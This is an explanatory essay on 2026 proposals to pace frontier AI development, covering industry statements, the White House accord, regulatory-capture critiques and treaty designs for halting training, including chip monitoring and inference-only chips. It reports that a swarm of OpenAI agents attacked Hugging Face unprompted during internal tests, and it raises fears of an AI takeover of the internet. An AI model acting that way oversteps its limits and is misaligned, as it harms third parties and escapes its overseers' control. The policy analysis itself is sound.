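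Employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

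Fortune (2026) called the wording of the frontier lab employees' open letter careful and slightly vague. The signatories wanted governments to prepare the means of slowing down, but as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The request is modest, but companies can hardly agree to slow down together if none of them can check that the others have.

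In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra year or two to work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended, could greatly reduce the danger.

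He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some of this would need government support for legal reasons. Antitrust law, for instance, generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output.
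3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. In a longer answer a few days later, reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting, and that government help was most clearly necessary for international coordination. He added that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the work is safe, before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable.

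According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger Amodei described, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside a company's own tests.

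*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they start training it and again before they release it. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. The authorities could stop the training or use of any model that did not meet the safety standard for its abilities (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). These rules would come close to ending the default of permission, at least in the United States, although developers could still begin training without a licence. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

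C5N's *OpenAI pidió que Estados Unidos lidere un esfuerzo mundial por fijar estándares* reports that OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki asked the United States to lead an international effort to write technical standards for frontier AI. They said the standards should leave room for new companies and for companies that publish their models. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people in intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Before passing each successive threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

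OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Perplexity is convenient because developers already use it. But later training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions, so a limit based on perplexity alone would be easy to get around. OpenAI does not name a body that would decide whether a developer's safeguards were sufficient, and without one each company would judge its own safeguards.

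The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked in 2023 for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading developer paused. In October 2025, the institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatories.

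ControlAI, a campaign group founded in London, also lobbies legislators for a ban. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign, but the statement they supported asks only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Both groups would leave most present uses of AI alone. An executive order of 29 September told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever they legally could, so American officials and campaigners may now mean very different things by the term.

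Under both OpenAI's proposal and the prohibition, a developer would have to meet conditions before it could build superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute would require scientists and the public to agree first. OpenAI also writes that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but its conditions for progress concern technical safeguards and do not include a public decision.

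### Companies that would rather police themselves

Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use for training, so a limit on training could reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues on other grounds. In Paris in June 2025, he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that people who wanted to develop it safely should do so in the open. In his view, developers who work in private should not expect the public to take their word that their work is safe.

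In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that publishing models lets many outsiders find and fix their faults and prevents a small group of companies from controlling the technology. He also doubted that secrecy would keep models from China, whose spies could steal them. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

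Openness helps outsiders study a model and is a reasonable answer to the fear of concentrated power. But a company cannot recall a model it has published, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. Publishing a finished model also doesn't show what happened during its training. According to Willison, Anthropic has replied that it never advocated a ban on open models.

The opponents have had some success in Washington. In May, the White House drafted an executive order giving the government 90 days to review the most capable models. According to PPC Land, President Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry figures, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and the order he eventually signed allows 30 days. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump also rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown in September,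 on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins".

On 29 September, both camps signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes these terms at length. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step".

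The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Auditors will examine whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company writes those controls, so weak ones could pass if they work as the company intended. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei counts the accord as progress because it supports outside evaluation across the industry, but it does not limit the pace of training.

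The signatories also wrote that it "may make sense" to put these steps into law as the technology develops. If lawmakers do this, the signatories will have written much of the law themselves, which critics of Anthropic and OpenAI fear.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave this fear its usual name in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In parts of the American South, Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday sales of alcohol for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also profited from the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable argument for it. Yandle thought such pairs explained why many regulations pass and survive.

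The theory also predicts that a rule's details will tend to favour the party with money at stake, because that party cares most about them. In 1977, for example, Congress amended US clean air law so that new coal-fired power stations in effect had to install equipment to remove sulphur, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, but the equipment rule also protected producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, who wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal.

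In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts competitors more. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $50 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 10 percent and might have to raise its prices or sell itself. The large developer could gain more from new customers than it spent on compliance.

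Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticizes Amodei in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams would let the leaders write the law and "close the club behind them". He also thinks Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could shut a model down.

The law Anthropic proposed in June would exempt most new companies. Its duties would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A company just above these thresholds would still bear a heavier burden than Anthropic, relative to its size.

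A large company can hire more lawyers to handle paperwork, but that would not reduce the effect of a waiting period. The wait would most disadvantage whichever developer gains most from using its newest model for research, while smaller competitors below the threshold could catch up. The rule therefore seems unlikely to be designed to protect the leader, unless the leader expects a rival to overtake it by using its own newest model for research.

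A company may ask for binding limits to freeze its lead or, if it is behind, to hold back the leader. Anthropic has been accused of both. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. When Amodei published his second essay in November, critics noted that Google was releasing new models quickly while he asked the government to intervene. Since leaders and followers can both have self-interested reasons to want limits, a company's position in the race is weak evidence of whether it is sincere.

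The suspicion is more plausible in China's case. Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. In the race game, this is the penalty on B alone. China's state-run *Global Times* called his plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei would reply that without a lead, democratic countries could not safely slow down at all. That may be true, but China would have little reason to join such a slowdown.

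### Costs paid before there is a rule

A company that promotes safety only to hurt its competitors should be unwilling to lose money for it before any rule exists. Such losses are therefore better evidence of sincerity than essays, provided that outsiders can tell what the company gave up.

OpenAI says that in September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", but it gives no figure for that cost. The pause came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and fear of lawsuits and further embarrassment would have been enough reason to pause.

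Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei calls this "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and he says no incident prompted it. In recent months, the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and begun to move more than 100 others. Reassigning staff is harder to fake than a delay, because those people can no longer work on making models more capable.

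But outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to train in November. It continued small-scale research and had released two new frontier models earlier that month, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Its shares, which had just begun trading, rose 5 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors do not seem to have expected a large loss. One day's trading is weak evidence, particularly because the essay announcing the delay also contained other news about the business. The outside evaluators now working with Anthropic could give better evidence by reporting whether the model had been ready.

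Anthropic's trial of a waiting period is also mixed evidence. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. It wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long. A developer willing to slow down only if others did would behave this way, but so would one that wanted a reputation for restraint without giving up much. The delay in training is stronger evidence, because Anthropic waited even though its February policy did not require a delay while competitors were close behind. It can end the delay at any time, however.

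Lobbying is another test, because a company has to take a position on actual wording. Anthropic supported the laws on frontier AI in California and New York and a bill in Illinois, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. It has been less consistent on enforcement. In 2024, it asked California's legislators to narrow a bill that would have let the state act against a developer before any harm occurred. It now wants an agency that can block dangerous models. Amodei says the company changed its mind as the risks grew, but it may instead find it easier to support a strict law that Congress is unlikely to pass soon.

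OpenAI's record is less consistent with its current position. It opposed the same California bill in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws. Its president, Greg Brockman, became a major personal donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that has campaigned against state regulation of AI. OpenAI now welcomes a federal framework with consistent requirements, which could leave developers with fewer duties than they have today if it replaced stricter state laws. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the safety rules.

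Amodei's general defence is that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that its example pushes other companies to improve. He writes that it supported regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture the regulators. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition leads companies to take risks. His main objection, which would stand even if Amodei's claims were all true, is that the head of one competitor should not decide how fast the industry moves.

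This is a stronger argument against the White House accord than against a binding law. Under the accord, each company designs its own controls and the public has to trust its motives. An agency that could stop a training run would not have to trust the companies' motives, although it would have to resist pressure from them when it wrote the detailed rules. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and if they introduce a bill that grants such powers, Anthropic and OpenAI will have to say whether they support it.

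## Proposed treaties to halt or slow frontier training

Amodei's proposed law would bind developers in the United States and leave an agreement with China for later. The day after Amodei published the proposal, Lifland (2026) objected in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it could not give researchers enough time. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks researchers need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, much longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume development only if China insisted on racing, and would then proceed as slowly as it safely could.

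In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a proposed agreement under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to large training runs. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which would replace the chips that can train models with chips that can only run them. A third proposal is for middle powers that do not want to wait for the superpowers. They would form a coalition and use trade penalties to press the United States and China into a halt.

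| | US–China halt (MIRI) | Hardwired pause | Middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | The United States and China | The United States and China, ideally with others | Middle powers |
| Main numbers | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed above 10²²; no more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites | About ten years | Takes effect when members have 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population |
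| Members' duties | Stop large training runs and dangerous research; declare chips | Stop making chips that can train models; phase out old ones | Accept limits and checks like MIRI's; restrict trade with nonmembers; punish breaches together |
| Who decides | A council of the two founders, which may add members; a technical body makes urgent changes | The two governments agree on the terms; some authority must approve models | Members agree in advance on red lines and the penalty for each |
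| Checks | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | A chip census, monitoring of chip factories, checks on old chips | The same kinds of check as MIRI's |
| Offer to joiners | Supervised computing power, technical help, a share of the costs paid | Continued use of approved models; shared sites for research | Trade with members; shared exposure to retaliation |
| Treatment of holdouts | No chips; import bans and sanctions; then cyber operations and seizure or destruction of hardware | No chips or chip-making equipment | Trade limits, then sanctions, embargo and full economic isolation; force in extreme cases |
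| Leaving and ending | Ends when superintelligence can be built safely, perhaps after decades; a state that leaves must help disable its clusters over 12 months | Ends after a decade or so; either side can resume if the other cheats | Pressure on a state ends when it joins; a state that leaves becomes a target again |

### What the United States and China would agree to

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer might catch up within a couple of years. The proposed agreement therefore starts with the United States and China and then tries to cover everyone else.

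The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the treaty's limit to train. People could keep using existing models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

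Inspectors can find a large stock of chips more easily than a banned training run, so the agreement also limits hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can carry out about 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not finish a banned run in any useful time. But it could reach 10²² in about two weeks, so it could secretly do some of the runs that need approval.

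Governments would look for existing chips by checking sales records, electricity use and intelligence reports, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, at least until engineers have developed tamper-resistant monitors to build into them. Inspectors could also visit at 24 hours' notice when there was a credible concern, according to MIRI.

Only the United States and China would have seats on the Executive Council at first. Scher and colleagues argue that a small group can change the agreement quickly, and they expect it to add other states with significant power. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same limit on training but has a council of 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Each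 member has one vote, and none has a veto. This would give smaller countries real influence, but the United States and China might refuse to join a body in which the others could outvote them and order an inspection of their data centres.

### Arms control and wartime alliances

Both drafts borrow from arms control. The START treaty of 1991, for example, took nine years to negotiate and limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each. Inspectors did not have to find every warhead, because a few dozen hidden ones would have made little difference to a country that kept thousands. A single hidden AI project could matter a great deal if no one can ever catch up with the first to build superintelligence. Unlike missiles, which can deter an attack without being launched, AI chips have to run to earn money, so inspectors also have to distinguish permitted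 uses of a chip from forbidden ones.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer match in some ways, since MIRI hopes for at least as many members and would use similar export controls. But that treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while MIRI's agreement would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from doing frontier training.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) mainly compares the agreement to alliances between rivals who faced a worse enemy. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union when Germany invaded it in 1941, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. The examples show that rivals can cooperate even at enormous expense. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its GDP.

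These wartime alliances formed only under extreme threat. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in 1939 and changed sides only because Germany attacked it. The essay concedes that people may not see AI as a clear, external or defeatable threat. The companies that would create the threat are among the most valuable in the two countries that would have to lead the alliance. Wartime alliances also tend to end with the war. The Chinese civil war resumed soon after Japan surrendered. A halt to AI might have to last for decades, with no invasion to keep its members united.

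### Would the halt hold?

The MIRI agreement assumes that both states that could block it are founding members. This removes one threat to the coalition's stability, because neither state can free ride on the other as long as both value safety.

Smaller countries have weaker reasons to join early. MIRI admits that monitoring costs most at the beginning, when few members share the work and many countries are outside. It wants the United States, China and other large economies to pay for this stage, which makes membership cheaper for countries that join later but could also encourage them to wait. The bans on chips and AI services from nonmembers are meant to counter this, and they would work best on countries that depend on the two founders for trade.

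On paper, MIRI's proposed agreement would be harder to leave than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which a state can leave on three months' notice. Withdrawal would take 12 months, during which the state would have to help disable its large clusters, and the other members could still act against it if it later raced towards superintelligence. These terms would be hardest to enforce against the two founders, the United States and China, where enforcement matters most, because nobody could make either dismantle its data centres against its will. The main deterrent to either founder leaving is that the other would then race too.

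The halt could work before every country had joined if those outside had few chips. A coalition of both superpowers and their close allies would control nearly all advanced chip production, and nonmembers' existing chips would wear out. MIRI lists several remaining risks: researchers could move to nonmember countries, members could secretly send work abroad, and states could rush to build superintelligence if they thought nobody could stop them in time.

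### Whether inspectors can keep up

Verification could also fail among the members if someone finds a way to fool the monitors, or if governments merely believe that someone has. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could then show rival inspectors everything their chips are doing or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm it. Either would be more convincing than remote monitoring, but members would give up much more than the agreement led them to expect, because the first option exposes commercial and military secrets and the second ends the income from existing models.

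Inspectors also have to find a breach in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pause between two leading powers holds only while each has time to answer a secret advance by the other, and that this time shrinks even when both comply, because computing power keeps growing. Suppose a secret project starting today would need 24 months to gain a decisive lead, and the other country would need 9 months to notice and respond. If the available computing power doubles every year, a project starting in one year would need only 12 months, and one starting in two years would need 6. The pause would then be unsafe, even though neither side had cheated or made a better model. MIRI's agreement would track new chips without ending their production, so it is exposed to this problem.

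Better algorithms have a similar effect. If researchers could train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, a training run that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 10²³. The 16 chips that anyone may keep without monitoring could complete it in five months. *Is a pause enforceable* suggests that every policy of this kind may have a breakdown point, at which a dangerous training run becomes too small for governments to catch.

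MIRI would let the technical body change the thresholds immediately, for 30 days unless the council objects. Starting with a low threshold also helps, because a pause that begins close to dangerous capabilities leaves little time to react. AI models now help to build their successors, so the last stretch of progress toward those capabilities will probably be the fastest. *AI Breakout Time* takes its title from nuclear diplomacy, where negotiators designed the 2015 deal with Iran so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb. Lower thresholds, however, bring more universities and small companies under supervision, and a threshold that keeps falling will eventually cover ordinary computers.

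### The ban on research

Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop the algorithms from improving. Their agreement would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the halt harder to verify. According to MIRI's summary of the articles, members' citizens and companies could not fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or equip banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Inspectors would interview researchers and work inside selected organizations, and anyone who exposed a violation could get protection and asylum.

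Governments have restricted knowledge before. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. In 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. AI research would be harder to contain because thousands of people already know the main methods, and ideas that improve a frontier model can also improve a translation tool.

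Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions would be narrow and that the coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer work. They admit that their plan would forgo useful AI and create some openings for authoritarian government. Some opponents of a pause think the authoritarian danger is much greater, because a system powerful enough to stop AI research everywhere could support a permanent global tyranny. Scher and colleagues think the present course carries more authoritarian risk than their agreement does, since advanced AI would itself be useful for surveillance and repression, but neither outcome has been observed. It is also unclear how an official would decide whether a paper was dangerous before anyone had built the system it might lead to.

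### Building the limit into the chips

The hardwired pause relies on hardware for more of this work. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a 2026 article by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday that Mint carried in English, sets out the proposal that the three and their co-authors had made that October. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which run a finished model but cannot practically train a new one. As these came into use, governments would phase out the old chips. Researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared work at sites under international control.

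According to the paper, a pause of this kind could last a decade or more. Companies could keep selling access to existing models. The pause would also deal directly with the shrinking time to respond, because the stock of chips that can train models would fall instead of growing. Leaving would be slow as well as costly, because once the old chips were gone, a country that wanted to race again would first have to make new ones, and the other country would probably notice.

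*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium, with one to four years of work needed. It warned that some of today's inference chips could be adapted for training without much effort, so designers would have to make future ones deliberately bad at it. One company, Taalas, already sells an extreme version, a chip with the model fixed permanently in the silicon. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that Taalas's first product runs Llama 3.1 8B, which is far smaller than a frontier model, and that nobody had independently tested the company's claims about the chip's speed. The chip also has some memory for add-ons that adjust the model, so the model's behaviour is not completely fixed.

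Until the new chips are ready, governments would have to find the old ones and check that nobody trains on them. Fithian told Nautilus that the tools for this are still immature, but that cheating would have to be on a huge scale. He estimated that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Businesses also declare expensive equipment to the tax authorities, so most chips leave a long paper trail.

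This answer is good for the first years of a pause but weaker for the last. If the number of chips needed to train a model like Astra halved every year, it would fall from 100,000 to about 3,000 after five years and about 100 after ten. A country that had hidden a few thousand chips at the start would gain more and more from them as everyone else gave theirs up. Eichengreen and colleagues recognize the problem. They say that the possible length of the pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient and that the agreement needs a thorough census of chips. They argue that states would still comply because they deal with each other repeatedly, but as in the race game, that works only if a state that cheats can still be made worse off in a later round.

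A temporary pause also has to achieve something before it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab whose current AI poses some danger for as long as it exists. If computing power does not grow during the pause and nobody learns anything, waiting only prolongs that danger. If computing power does grow, the lab can get through the later, riskier stages faster when it resumes. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated hazard and later avoids 0.201, but a pause that starts after about 13 months does more harm than good. Even the early pause might add risk if faster progress is disproportionately dangerous. The hardwired pause would prevent training capacity from growing, so in this model its value depends on what safety researchers learn in those ten years. Some of that learning probably requires training models, which would make the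 shared research sites essential to the plan.

The rule that chips may run only approved models would let whoever approves the models decide which companies could sell AI. The paper warns that existing developers could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. Such a pause might be very profitable for OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Whether the danger justifies the cost

Holliday said that he and his co-authors studied only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can be confident that the other is pausing. MIRI imagines a similar case, in which one government is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Neither government has publicly taken that position.

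The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes the danger itself. It notes that the Future of Life Institute warned of disaster in 2023, but three years later humanity has survived and US unemployment is only 4.3 percent. Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want faster AI development, made a similar objection when the AI Futures Project proposed its own temporary US–China pause in July.

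Humanity's survival so far is reasonable evidence against anyone who predicted its end by 2026, but much weaker evidence about the systems the treaties concern, which are more capable than any yet built. Evidence that such systems would be dangerous is also limited. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These are opinions about something without precedent, and would remain so however many experts were surveyed.

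The disagreement matters because the right policy depends heavily on the size of the risk. Suppose a 20-year halt would completely remove a 10 percent risk that AI kills all 8 billion people. The halt would save 800 million lives on average, so it would be worthwhile unless the delay caused more than 40 million deaths a year, for example because medicines came too late. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so the delay is very unlikely to cause that many deaths. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the halt would be worthwhile only if the delay caused fewer than 400,000 deaths a year, and an optimist about AI and medicine could easily believe that it would cause more. The calculation leaves out the loss of future generations, which would strengthen the case for a halt, and doubt about whether the halt would work, which would weaken it.

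MIRI replies that governments may support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or a rival's military advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States has a reason to avoid a race even if it doesn't believe AI will cause extinction, because at most one country can win and the United States cannot be certain that it would be the winner. They also think that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an agreement would be easier to reach, but China would have less reason to make concessions for one.

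### Middle powers that would not wait

The middle-power design starts from the weak position of countries that cannot compete in the AI race, and it does not assume that either superpower wants to stop. Such a country could ally itself with a superpower and hope to share in its success, a strategy that the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager" and describes as a bad bet. The strategy works only if the superpower keeps its AI under control, which the ally cannot ensure, and then respects the ally's sovereignty when it no longer needs any allies. A superpower with an overwhelming advantage would not have to consider that its ally might leave, as the stronger partner in an ordinary alliance does.

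The argument depends on AI giving the winner that kind of advantage. The designers expect that whoever first automates AI research will have a lead that grows without limit. Rendall and colleagues report several doubts. James Fearon, for instance, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence, and other analysts expect spies to steal any breakthrough before long. If these skeptics are right, an alliance is still a sensible way for a middle power to protect itself, and it has more to lose by joining a coalition against its protector.

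The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. On rough current figures, the European Union and India together would just pass both thresholds. Without India, the coalition would need several other populous countries. This minimum participation clause makes it easier to sign early, because no signatory has to confront a superpower before the coalition has some economic weight.

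Once the agreement was in force, members would stop selling AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. Each further step by an outsider towards superintelligence would trigger a penalty set in advance, ranging from tighter export controls to cutting all economic ties. Members would act simultaneously, so the target could not easily single one out for retaliation.

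Acting together is the most important and probably the most fragile part. Few middle powers have a frontier developer to restrain, so their main burden would be the loss of trade with the United States or China. Each would be better off if the others imposed the sanctions and it did not. A coalition of the minimum size would leave out up to 80 percent of the world economy, and a superpower could offer one member a good trade deal or threaten to withdraw military protection. Treating everyone alike spreads the retaliation but does not make a private exemption less attractive. Leaving would become costly only when the coalition was much larger.

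The coalition also would not make AI much safer until a superpower changed course, because its members' own restraint removes little of the danger. The designers hope that the coalition's growth will eventually reverse the superpowers' incentives. If the United States joined, China would face penalties from both the United States and the middle powers, and the United States would face the equivalent if China joined. Each might therefore want to join before its rival. But a superpower that joined would have to stop its own training before its rival did, so it would have to believe that the coalition could stop the rival too.

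The coalition would use force as a last resort. It would treat extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let its members claim a right of self-defence. But members cannot create that right against outsiders by agreeing on it among themselves. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and states have long disputed how early a threatened country may act. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned it.

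MIRI's agreement escalates similarly, from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or destroying hardware, and it cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with a country that pursues dangerous technology. Neither example is reassuring, since North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions, and Iran's enemies sabotaged its nuclear programme for years before Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025.

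A partial reply is that racing could also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave governments unsure who was ahead and afraid of a sudden shift in power, which could make them quick to attack in a crisis. Still, nobody has shown that enforcing a halt would be safer than racing, and that surely depends on which country is the target. Two superpowers could shut down a project in a small country without much risk of a large war. But the government of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads would know that middle powers could not do the same to it.

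The designers consider timing very important. Trade penalties might deter a government while superintelligence still seemed distant, but a government that thought it was close to total victory might accept almost any temporary loss to achieve it.

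## Whether the rules can change without the United States and China

A middle-power coalition would have to bind American and Chinese developers without either government joining. This is difficult because the United States and China are blocking states, meaning that limits on frontier training cannot work without their consent or compliance. But a coalition may be able to get compliance without consent. American companies, for example, obey European privacy law in Europe, although Washington never agreed to it. Supporters of acting without the superpowers hope AI developers will likewise follow rules that their own governments reject.

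Neither government can block every rule, however. Other countries could still share incident reports or test models in their own languages without them.

### What the two governments want

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that his government has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

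Trump is more open to rules that he negotiates himself. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) adds that he ruled out regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". At home, his administration relies on the voluntary White House accord. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that the six companies have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027.

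The American position could change. VOA reports that Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her party will control Congress from January, but Trump could veto a bill to do this.

China talks more readily about international cooperation, but it has not publicly offered to slow down. Its current five-year plan puts AI-powered robotics at the centre of industrial policy, according to Brookings. China also has less reason than the United States to accept a freeze, because its developers are behind and American chip controls are meant to keep them there.

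### What they have agreed with each other

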